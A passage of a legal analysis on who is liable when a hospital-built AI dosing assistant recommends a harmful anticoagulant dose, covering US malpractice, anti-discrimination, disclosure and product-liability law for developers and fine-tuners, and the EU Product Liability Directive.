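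The patient also needs the right expert. Holland & Knight (2018) describes a New Jersey case over a patient's death in which a doctor's program included a combination of two drugs. The trial judge rejected the family's expert, a cardiologist, for lacking software expertise. The appeal court reversed this in March 2018, allowing a cardiologist to testify that the combination was dangerous. In the anticoagulant case, a pharmacist or a blood specialist could explain why the dose was wrong without knowing how the model produced it. That would prove the error, but to prove that the hospital trained or tested the model carelessly, the patient would probably need someone who knows how competent hospitals do this.

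Building software is unlikely to take a hospital outside malpractice law. Mello and Guha note that the court in *Sampson* dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against a software developer partly because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. A hospital is still a healthcare provider when it builds software. Courts have also usually refused to apply strict product liability to hospitals, on the ground that they provide a service. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania did so in *Cafazzo v. Central Medical Health Services* (1995), which concerned a defective jaw implant that the hospital had not made. A patient suing a hospital that built its own software could try to distinguish *Cafazzo* on that basis, and would have a much better argument if the hospital had supplied its model to others. Whether the assistant needed FDA clearance is a separate question, but the lack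 of a required clearance could support a negligence claim.

### The federal rule on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. One of its regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits a hospital from using such tools to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination.

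The federal health department, HHS, defines these tools as anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, regardless of who built it or whether it is a medical device. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists formulas, calculators and treatment guidance among the examples. An assistant that reads whole patient records will almost always use age and sex as inputs, so the hospital should have compared its error rates by age and sex. Serious kidney disease can also count as a disability. A model that regularly recommends overdoses for patients with kidney disease might therefore raise a discrimination problem as well as a safety one, though a single wrong dose would not prove discrimination.

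The rule on decision tools has survived two recent changes. In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, but it left this rule in place, and the Federal Register (2026) notice of 2 June confirms that the other provisions remain in force. In July 2026, HHS stopped treating unintentional racial disparities as violations of Title VI, an older civil rights law, although it may still use statistics as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that this change applies only to Title VI. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 also covers policies that appear neutral but have discriminatory effects. HHS may be less inclined to enforce Section 1557 that way, particularly for race.

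Patients can sue under Section 1557, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they cannot recover damages for emotional distress. For the patient with the bleed, the rule is probably more useful as evidence that the hospital should have tested the assistant on different groups.

### State laws on telling patients

No general federal rule requires a hospital to tell patients that a doctor consulted a model. State laws vary widely, and most do not cover a tool that only doctors see.

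| State | Rule | Would it cover the anticoagulant assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, since September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes must tell patients and review the records it creates | Probably |
| Texas, since January 2026 | Providers must disclose AI used in diagnosis or treatment when care begins | Yes |
| California, since January 2025 | Facilities must label clinical messages to patients that generative AI wrote | No |
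| Utah | Health professionals must disclose some uses of AI to the people they serve | Probably not, because the patient never interacts with it |
| Arizona, from January 2027 | Behavioural health professionals must obtain and document consent to services that involve AI | No |

Texas law goes furthest. In *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, the Texas Medical Association reads the 2025 law as covering treatment recommendations based on a patient's records, but notes that the law does not specify how to tell the patient. The 2026 law requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure, with limited exceptions for emergencies, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. The law firm Akerman adds that practitioners must personally review AI recommendations before making a clinical decision. If the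 bleed happened in Texas, a doctor who copied the dose without checking it may have breached that duty too.

The state's attorney general enforces the 2026 law, which gives patients no right to sue. None of these laws requires anyone to tell the patient how often the model is wrong. A notice that the hospital uses AI doesn't excuse negligence, because agreeing to the use of AI isn't consent to careless treatment.

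The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommend that hospitals notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant. This wording leaves each hospital to decide when to do either.

### Non-disclosure and informed consent

In a 2024 Stanford HAI article, Mello warned that patients who feel inadequately informed can add an informed consent claim to a malpractice claim. Doctors must tell patients about a treatment's important risks and the reasonable alternatives. In about half the states, the test is what a reasonable patient would want to know, and in the others it is what doctors normally disclose. The patient must usually also show that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if properly informed, and that the undisclosed risk caused the injury.

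The patient in the anticoagulant case could argue that an untested model's role in choosing the dose was important information. Some jurors would sympathise, since six in ten Americans are uncomfortable with AI in healthcare, according to the same article. The patient could also compare the model to an inexperienced surgeon. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a patient use evidence that her surgeon had not disclosed his limited experience with a difficult brain operation.

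Most of the objections are persuasive, however. Consent law concerns the treatment, and doctors don't normally have to disclose the textbooks, calculators or colleagues they consulted. Other courts have declined to require even surgeons to disclose their experience, as a Washington appeal court did in *Whiteside v. Lukson* (1997). Causation is even harder to prove. The patient needed an anticoagulant, and a reasonable person told that the doctor had used AI would probably have taken it anyway, perhaps after asking the doctor to check the dose. The patient's real objection would have been to the wrong dose, which the malpractice claim already covers.

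The informed-consent claim may also fail against the hospital even if it succeeds against the doctor. Many courts place the duty to obtain consent on the doctor, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in *Valles v. Albert Einstein Medical Center* (2002) that a hospital was not vicariously liable for a doctor's failure to obtain it. The rule is based on the doctor's control over the conversation with the patient. It makes less sense if the hospital knew that its assistant made dosing errors and told neither the doctor nor the patient, because the doctor could not then disclose the risk.

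## Can a US patient sue the developer or the fine-tuner?

The patient in the anticoagulant case can sue the technology company that trained the original model and the small firm that fine-tuned it, but either claim would be harder to win than one against the hospital. The claim against the firm is stronger because the firm fine-tuned the model for medical use. No US court appears to have ruled on an open-weight model that a hospital ran itself. The closest guides are two decisions about medical software and a growing number of lawsuits against chatbot makers.

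The patient has a financial reason to try. Caps on malpractice damages, such as California's, protect healthcare providers and generally don't protect software companies.

### Whether a model is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough. *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells, found that most decisions pointed against treating computerised information as a product. The firm's later article, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, still describes courts as reluctant to do so, particularly when software only informs or advises.

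Courts are most reluctant to apply product liability when the information itself causes the harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the book's content was not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it accepted as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce its intended result. A dosing assistant resembles the charts more than the encyclopedia, because a doctor uses it to decide how to treat a particular patient.

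In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a federal trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, applied a similar distinction to a language model. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become dependent on the app's chatbots, died by suicide. The judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims that arose from ideas or expressions within it. The ruling had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. No jury tested them, because Character.AI settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

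Under *Garcia*, the patient would do better to complain that the model presents doubtful answers as certain than that it got one dose wrong, because the first complaint is about design and the second is about content. The companies would reply that separating design from content makes little sense for bare weights, which have no age checks or menus and only generate text.

The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge would not accept this at such an early stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. FIRE, a free speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The speech argument is probably weaker for a drug dose than for a fictional character's conversation.

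The patient can avoid the question of whether the model is a product by suing for negligence, but the companies would dispute that they owed the patient a duty of care. In *Garcia*, the judge found a duty because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. A developer that publishes weights loses that control on release, although it decided how to train the model and whether to release it.

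### Free downloads

Strict liability also applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products commercially, though giving a product away doesn't necessarily exempt them. In *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court held that a company that gives away an advertising sample in the hope of later sales is in the same position as a seller. A technology company that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services is in a similar position, as is a small firm that hopes to sell support, but a university that publishes a model for research is not.

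No court appears to have decided whether releasing weights for free is commercial distribution. *Garcia* doesn't settle the question, because Character.AI was free to use but also sold a premium version for $9.99 a month, which the boy had bought. The developer could argue that it earns nothing from the hospital and may not even know that the hospital uses its model. That argument is reasonable, but a company that hands out free samples could make much the same one.

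### The model as a component

The assistant also contained the hospital's search software and interface, so the companies would argue that they supplied at most a component. Under the rule applied in *Garcia*, a component's supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component, and the integration made the finished product defective.

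The judge found it plausible that Google was liable as a component maker. The mother alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and supplied the computing power it could not have existed without. If Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public, that would not have been enough.

That last point may not protect every developer that publishes weights. The judge compared the situation to a generic drug maker copying a brand-name drug's label, but a hospital that downloads weights runs the file the developer made, so the developer has supplied more than an idea to copy.

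The technology company took no part in building the assistant, so the patient would have to prove that the weights themselves were defective. A general-purpose component isn't defective merely because a buyer puts it to an unsuitable use. The restatement applies this rule to basic raw materials such as sand and gravel. The comparison is limited, because a language model is much more complex than sand and its developer makes many design choices.

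The patient must also show that the defect existed when the model left the company's control. *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, shows how a court can separate a supplier's choices from a hospital's. After removing a 25-year-old man's gall bladder, a surgeon used Cerner's software to order continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen. One of the menu options she chose set the start time to 10 a.m. the next day, a time the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed the time she had entered the order. Nobody monitored the patient's oxygen continuously overnight, and he suffered brain damage.

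The trial judge ruled for Cerner, partly because the hospital had configured much of the software. Yeary (2020), a defence lawyer, noted that drug and device cases seldom involve changes made after sale. The appeal court reversed by two votes to one and sent the design and warning claims to trial. Cerner, not the hospital, had built in the misleading time display and the option to approve a group of orders without reading each one. The appeal decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

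Cerner had hard-coded the time display, so the hospital could not change it. A hospital with open weights can change any part of the model, which helps the developer, but being allowed to change the weights does not enable the hospital to find a dangerous fault among billions of numbers. Comparing answers from the developer's, fine-tuner's and hospital's versions is a better guide to where the fault arose. If the developer's original already ignores kidney results, the fault existed at release. If only the hospital's version ignores them, both companies have a strong defence.

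### The doctor's decision

Both companies would blame the doctor, who could have checked the kidney results. In *Lowe*, the appeals court explained that an injury can have several legal causes under Virginia law, and that the patient's family did not have to rule out mistakes by the surgeon, nurses or hospital. To escape liability on this ground, Cerner would have to prove that someone else's negligence had entirely replaced its own as the cause. A mistake that Cerner's negligence had set in motion would not count.

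On that reasoning, the doctor's error would not automatically protect the companies from liability, because the model's answer prompted it. Experiments have shown that doctors sometimes follow wrong AI advice, so the companies could have foreseen the error.

Judge Wilkinson, who dissented in *Lowe*, thought the software's role was too remote. The hospital had used it for six years without mishap, a later screen showed the correct start time, and staff had missed a scheduled check on the patient. He believed the family had sued Cerner only because it could pay. His argument is stronger in the anticoagulant case, because the doctor knew the dose and had access to the kidney results, while the surgeon in *Lowe* did not realise what she had ordered. A jury could reasonably decide either way.

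A developer may be better protected if it never took responsibility for the medical decision. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a 29-year-old died after a heart screening program reported normal results. HeartWise's licence left final decisions about patient care to the clinic. The Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise because the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing the patient and referring him to a specialist.

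*Sampson* protects developers less than this suggests. The court recognised that HeartWise was responsible for the accuracy of its software's rules, but the patient's widow had not alleged that those rules were wrong or that the program was badly designed. Her cardiology expert said he was not criticising HeartWise, because the program was meant for people in their fifties and the clinic should not have used it on a 29-year-old. A patient who alleged and proved that a model's weights were defective would have a different case.

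The claim against the doctors also survived for a narrower reason than Mello and Guha suggest. When the doctors asked for judgment without a trial, they did not challenge the negligence allegations, so the court did not decide whether they should have questioned the software's result.

HeartWise still faced a fraud claim over its advertising. Its brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and there was evidence that its website had helped persuade the patient to book. The patient in the anticoagulant case never saw either company's marketing, so they would struggle to bring a similar claim. HeartWise also had a contract with the clinic and processed each patient's data itself, whereas neither the developer nor the fine-tuner dealt with the hospital or its patients.

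### Warnings to the doctor

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. Courts developed the rule because patients can get these products only through a doctor. The same reasoning fits an assistant that only doctors use, but it is unclear whether courts would extend the rule to software that is not a prescription device.

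Even if they did, the companies would need to show that an adequate warning reached the doctor, but a notice on a download page reaches the hospital's engineers. A firm whose page advised against clinical use, as Saama's does for OpenBioLLM, would argue that it had warned a sophisticated buyer and had no way to contact the doctors. That is a good argument, because only the hospital controlled the screen on which the doctor read the answer.

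*Lowe* gives the patient some support. The appeal court treated the surgeon as a user whom Cerner had a duty to warn, even though the hospital had bought the software. It left open whether Cerner could rely on the hospital's own expertise as a defence, and said Cerner would have to prove that defence. Cerner had a commercial relationship with the hospital, which would have made it easier to pass on a warning.

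The rule generally applies only to failure-to-warn claims. It would not defeat a claim that the companies should have designed the model differently.

### Overconfidence as a design defect

Most states require a patient who alleges a bad design to show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs often lose because they point to the software's error without identifying the flaw behind it. A patient could be more specific by alleging that the model expressed more certainty than its accuracy justified and that better calibration was the safer alternative.

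The alternative design appears feasible, because training methods and temperature scaling have both improved calibration in tests. McGuireWoods' *Decisions in Pelvic Mesh Suit Clarify West Virginia Products Liability Law* reports a July 2024 ruling that, under West Virginia law, an alternative design must substantially reduce the risk of the injury but need not eliminate it.

One of the experts in *Lowe* also cited a federal usability standard for health records that lists "Inadequate Feedback About Automation" as a cause of user error. The order screen did not show the surgeon that the software had chosen a different start time. An assistant that does not show when its answer is uncertain could have the same flaw. But that standard concerns the interface, which the hospital designed in the anticoagulant case.

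The companies' best reply is that better calibration might not have prevented this bleed. Temperature scaling changes the confidence figure, not the answer, so it would have helped only if the assistant had displayed a warning and the doctor had acted on it. Suppose a warning system flagged 90 of every 100 wrong doses, about the share of Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers that token probabilities caught in the test by Bentegeac and colleagues. If doctors corrected half of the flagged doses, the system would prevent 45 of the 100 errors. That would reduce risk substantially, but the warning would still more likely than not have failed to help this patient. On these figures, doctors would have to correct more than 56% of flagged errors for the patient to prove causation.

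The real figures could be worse, because that test used multiple-choice questions and also flagged many right answers. The patient would need evidence about this question, such as a test showing that a better-calibrated version expresses serious doubt about the dose.

The technology company can also argue that because it published the weights, anyone running the model could read the token probabilities and use them to build a warning. It could add that later fine-tuning may have damaged the released model's calibration. The small firm can also argue that the token probabilities were available, but its own fine-tuning may have caused the overconfidence.

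An alternative design that corrected the dose would be easier to connect to the injury. For example, the firm could have trained the model on pairs of cases that differed only in kidney function, or released it with software that looked up the drug's label. Overconfidence therefore probably works better as a supporting argument than as the patient's whole case.

### Failure to warn of known error rates

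The patient could also argue that a company knew how often the model made dangerous errors and didn't disclose it. In *Lowe*, a single complaint from a doctor at another hospital in 2009 was enough for a jury to consider whether Cerner knew of the danger. The doctor had reported that the software delayed a patient's medication until the next day. The complaint didn't mention any injury, but Cerner responded by making the start time more visible on that hospital's screens.

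A developer of open weights receives no logs from hospitals and may get few complaints, but its own tests and public bug reports can still alert it to problems. Suppose the small firm had found an error rate of 22.5% for patients with poor kidney function but published only the overall rate of 6%. It would have known of a serious danger that was not obvious to users, and a one-sentence warning would have taken almost no effort.

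The firm could reply that its figure described a version the hospital later changed, but this is a weak reply unless the hospital's fine-tuning made the fault much worse, because the original result would still have been a reason to test. The firm would have a better argument that a warning would have made no difference. Under the Florida law applied in *Garcia*, a user's failure to read a warning defeats this kind of claim. A hospital that ignored a notice against all clinical use might also have ignored a more specific warning.

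A company that never measured the error rate can't disclose it. The technology company could reasonably argue that it can't test every medical use of a general-purpose model, and that everyone knows such models make mistakes. The small firm would find it harder to defend not testing a medical model on common, dangerous drugs. Hogan Lovells says that developers of health AI have to disclose uncertainty without overstating the risk or making the tool less useful. This is difficult with a general warning, but much easier with an error rate the company has already measured.

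### Lawsuits over chatbots

The pending case closest to the anticoagulant case concerns ChatGPT. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in a California state court. He alleges that dangerous and inaccurate advice caused him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

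A ruling for Winters could help establish that medical advice from a language model can be a defective product. But Winters used the chatbot himself, so no doctor reviewed the advice before he acted on it. OpenAI also ran the model, designed its interface and could change it at any time. In the anticoagulant case, the hospital had that control.

Other cases are further removed from hospital care. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer of open weights knows even less about its users, but it can much more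 easily foresee that a doctor will rely on a medical model than that a user will commit a crime.

Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories for plaintiffs, such as *Garcia*, may offer false hope because these rulings only allow a case to continue.

### When FDA approval bars a claim

Federal law can preempt, or block, a patient's state-law suit against a device manufacturer. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. A jury's verdict that a manufacturer should have used another design can count as such a requirement.

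Whether federal law bars a patient's claims depends on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval after reviewing its safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer needed the agency's permission for any design change that affected safety. The US Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's state claims about the catheter's design and labelling. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements, for example by replacing an approved model's weights without the FDA's permission where it was required.

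In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker part cleared through the 510(k) route, because a finding of equivalence to an older device did not impose a specific federal design that a state verdict could contradict. Mello and Guha write that preemption protects certain devices the FDA has "cleared", but clearance usually gives no such protection. The law is less settled for devices that came through the De Novo route.

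The FDA has never reviewed exempt decision support, tools covered by enforcement discretion or general-purpose weights, so a verdict against their makers cannot contradict a design the agency approved. Neither company in the anticoagulant case could therefore use this defence. A company that took a high-risk dosing device through premarket approval would be better protected from patients' lawsuits than one that put a medical model online without any review.

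### Developer and fine-tuner

The differences between the two companies affect almost every part of the patient's case:

| Issue | Technology company | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Medical use | One of many possible uses | The reason for its training |
| Component defence | Strong, if the model was general-purpose | Weaker, because it adapted the model for medicine |
| Origin of the fault | Responsible only if the original had it | May be responsible for faults it added or passed on |
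| Expected testing | General abilities and limits | Common medical tasks, such as dosing |
| Expected warning | General unreliability | Results for drugs and patient groups |

Choosing a medical purpose makes injury to patients easier to foresee, which supports a duty to test and warn. It also makes the firm responsible for more than its own changes. Under strict liability, a manufacturer is normally liable for a product with a defective part, even if another company made the part. If courts treat the firm's model as a product, the firm could not escape liability just by showing that the original model already ignored kidney results.

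The firm could reply that it published research material and that the hospital turned it into a clinical tool. That would be convincing if the firm's page described only research and clearly advised against using the model in patient care. If the page also promoted the model as an assistant for doctors, a jury might not take the warning seriously. A disclaimer of all liability would help even less, because courts have historically not let product makers disclaim liability for personal injury, as Mello told Stanford's Scope blog.

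A developer can lose the advantage of being a general supplier if it promotes its model for medicine. Google, for example, has released MedGemma, a version of its open-weight Gemma models for health applications. A developer that promotes a model for medicine is in much the same position as the small firm, but is more likely to be able to pay a large award.

If the developer is foreign, the patient must also find a US court with power over it. Several of the models that hospitals run come from Chinese companies. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear a worker's claim against a British manufacturer that had sold its machines through a US distributor but had not targeted that state. A foreign developer that only put its weights on a public website could likewise argue that it never targeted the patient's state. That argument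 would be harder to make for a developer that sold cloud services to customers there.

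## Who must compensate a patient in the EU?

In the EU, the patient in the anticoagulant case may have a strict liability claim against the hospital for a defective product, which US courts have mostly refused to allow. A hospital that makes its own software can count as the manufacturer. The claim comes from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The patient can also sue over careless treatment under national law.

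### The hospital as manufacturer

In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a product that a hospital had made for its own patients. The pharmacy of a Danish public hospital made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and a second hospital under the same county authority used it on a kidney that Henning Veedfald was due to receive from his brother. Crystals from the fluid blocked an artery, and the kidney became unusable. The county argued that the fluid had never left its hospitals and so had not been put into circulation, and that tax-funded care had no economic purpose. The Court rejected both arguments.

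The new directive includes this result in its text. It counts anyone who makes a product "for their own use" as a manufacturer, and it defines putting a product into service as first using it in the course of a commercial activity. The recitals, which explain the directive but do not bind on their own, count products made for publicly funded services as commercial. The hospital in the anticoagulant case built the assistant and used it to treat patients, so it is probably the manufacturer whether it is public or private. The in-house exemption in device law removes the need for an outside certificate but does not protect the hospital from this claim.

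Someone who substantially modifies another manufacturer's product outside that manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer. The hospital might prefer to be classed as a modifier, because a modifier escapes liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. The hospital could try this defence if tests showed that the technology company's original model already ignored kidney results, but the defence would probably fail. Fine-tuning often changes weights throughout a model, and the hospital also added search software, an interface and a medical purpose, which looks more like making a new product. The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for any defective component it builds in.

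A hospital that buys a finished assistant is in a different position. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at a public hospital in Besançon, France. The Court held that the 1985 directive did not govern the liability of a care provider that only used a defective product made by someone else. National law could make the hospital pay even if it was not at fault, as French law did, as long as the manufacturer could still be held liable.

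### Whether weights are software

EU law now expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. Information is not a product, and the recitals give e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples of information. The hospital's finished assistant is clearly software, but bare weights are harder to classify.

Model weights are more like a working part of a program than a text for programmers to read, because a computer uses them directly to calculate every answer. This fits the directive's recitals, which connect software with damage caused "through its execution". In its bill to bring the directive into German law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government takes the view that the directive leaves "software" undefined and so open to future technology.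 The technology company could still argue that a file of weights is only a list of numbers, which does nothing until another program loads it. But even if weights are not software on their own, they might be a defective component, which the directive defines as any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into a product.

All three defendants could also argue that the wrong dose is information, and that wrong information does not make a product defective. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on a painful joint for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. However, the newspaper only printed advice that a person had written, whereas the assistant generated the dose itself.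 If wrong advice never counted as a defect, the directive would cover AI that controls an infusion pump but not AI that tells a doctor how to set one. A court will probably treat the assistant's answer as a software malfunction, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

### Free and open-source releases

The directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply non-commercially. A company that releases weights would need to show that its licence qualifies and that the release was not commercial.

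According to the recitals, such licences let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. Meta's Llama licences probably don't qualify, as under the AI Act, because very large companies need Meta's permission. A licence that prohibited medical use would have the same problem, so a developer that added such a ban to protect itself could lose the exclusion. Advice against clinical use, like Saama's for OpenBioLLM, doesn't change what a licence allows, but OpenBioLLM is built on Llama 3 and inherits Meta's terms. The recitals also refer to openly shared source code, and it is unclear from them how this applies to a model whose developer publishes the weights but not the training code or data. A model could therefore qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption but not for this exclusion.

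The licence will seldom determine whether a manufacturer is liable. A manufacturer is liable only if it placed the product on the market or put it into service, and the directive defines both as commercial acts. A university that publishes weights under a research-only licence fails the open-source test, but it is still not liable if it proves that it supplied the model non-commercially.

The more important question is therefore whether a company's free release is commercial. The company would point to the recitals, under which publishing open-source software in a public repository does not normally count as putting it on the market. The recitals' examples of commercial supply are charging a price and collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility, and a simple download may involve neither. The patient would reply that the directive covers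 products supplied "free of charge" and that the recitals give sponsoring campaigns as an example. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, supports the patient's argument. Its recitals treat an intention to make money, for example through a platform on which the maker sells other services, as a sign of commercial supply.

A technology company that gives away weights and sells hosted access to the same model is probably acting commercially, and so is a small firm that publishes a medical model to attract customers for support contracts. A company that earns nothing from a model or related services can reasonably argue for exclusion, even though its employees wrote the software at work.

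The exclusion protects the original developer of non-commercial open-source software, but a manufacturer that builds the software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software. In the anticoagulant case, the patient could still recover compensation from the hospital even if both companies were excluded.

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A hospital that downloads weights from a Chinese developer for its own use is probably not an importer, because it doesn't supply them to anyone. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, but exempts open-source models without systemic risk. The only defendants the patient can easily sue may then be the hospital and the small firm, if the firm is in the EU.

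### What makes the model defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What the public may expect depends on the product's purpose, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. Nobody can reasonably expect a language model never to make a mistake, so one wrong answer does not necessarily prove a defect. But an assistant that doctors use for dosing should take account of kidney results in the patient's record. If it regularly ignores them, a court would very likely find it defective.

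The argument that the hospital expected doctors to check each dose is weaker under the directive than in a negligence claim. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the recitals mention people who fail to concentrate while operating machinery. A manufacturer therefore has to expect that some doctors will follow wrong advice. The hospital also can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming someone else who contributed to the injury.

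Strict liability matters most when the fault is rare. Suppose the model recommends a dangerous dose only for one unusual combination of drugs, which appears in one question in 10,000. A hospital that tested the model on 1,000 questions might well have taken reasonable care, which would be a good defence to negligence. Under the directive, it would have to prove that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Known methods could have revealed this one with enough test questions, so the hospital would probably be liable. The patient would still have to show that such a rare fault made the assistant less safe than people are entitled to expect.

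A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This is the companies' best defence if only the hospital's version ignores kidney results. The defence does not cover a failure to supply software updates needed for safety if those updates are within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply them. A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version but can't install it for the hospital. If the developer published one and the hospital ignored it, the developer has a good defence. If it knew of a dangerous fault and published nothing, the patient could argue that it still had enough control to be liable.

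### Evidence and presumptions

The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove than in an ordinary claim. Once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court can also require the defendant to compile new documents from existing records and present them in an understandable form. The hospital might have to produce its test results, version records and logs. A patient who sues the developer might obtain test results that the hospital never received with the download, although the court can protect trade secrets.

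The German government estimates that German claimants will ask for such disclosure in about 1,000 cases a year and that a company will need about 40 minutes to comply. Forty minutes may be enough for an ordinary appliance, but compiling the training and test history of a language model would take much longer.

The court must also presume certain facts in the patient's favour, though the defendant can rebut them:

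| What the court presumes | When | In the anticoagulant case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The hospital withholds test results it still has |
| Defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The assistant did not meet the Medical Device Regulation's performance requirements |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm | Probably not, because the answer looked normal |
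| Causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Bleeding is a typical result of an overdose |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely | The patient would have to explain how the model works inside |

Device law affects compensation through the presumption for breaches of safety requirements. If the hospital never established that the assistant was safe for dosing, the breach concerns the risk that injured the patient. The presumption probably does not apply if the hospital only failed to record why no equivalent device on the market would do, because that breach has little to do with bleeding.

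A hospital that deletes its logs after 30 days, as Bonn does with its chats, may no longer have the conversation when the patient sues. The directive requires disclosure only of evidence at the defendant's disposal, so an ordinary deletion does not automatically lead to a presumption. But a product that cannot keep logs when the law requires it to be able to do so breaches a safety requirement.

The presumption of causation could change the outcome of the earlier US example, in which the claim failed because the probability that the overdose caused the bleed was only 43%. Once an EU patient has proved the defect, it is presumed to have caused the bleed unless the hospital rebuts the presumption. The hospital could cite the same 43%, which suggests that most such bleeds would have happened anyway. The directive does not specify how much evidence a rebuttal requires, so courts in different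 countries may disagree.

Under the presumption for complex cases, the patient must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a word the directive does not define. The recitals describe it as less than the high degree of probability that national courts often require. Most courts would probably want a probability above 50%, so a patient who relied on this presumption alone could lose if the probability were 43%.

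### Missing information about uncertainty

Missing information can make a product defective, because the court must consider the product's labelling and instructions. But a hospital can't rely on a warning, because under the recitals it does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

The clearest example is a known weakness that the hospital doesn't disclose. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the assistant gets 22.5% of doses wrong for patients with poor kidney function but only 6% overall, and the hospital tells its doctors only the overall figure. Doctors then have no reason to avoid the assistant where it is dangerous, even if it is safe enough for other patients. The Medical Device Regulation already requires instructions to describe performance and remaining risks, so the omission could also lead the court to presume a defect. From August 2028, a breach of the AI Act's information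 duties could lead to the same presumption for high-risk medical devices, though probably not for exempt in-house ones.

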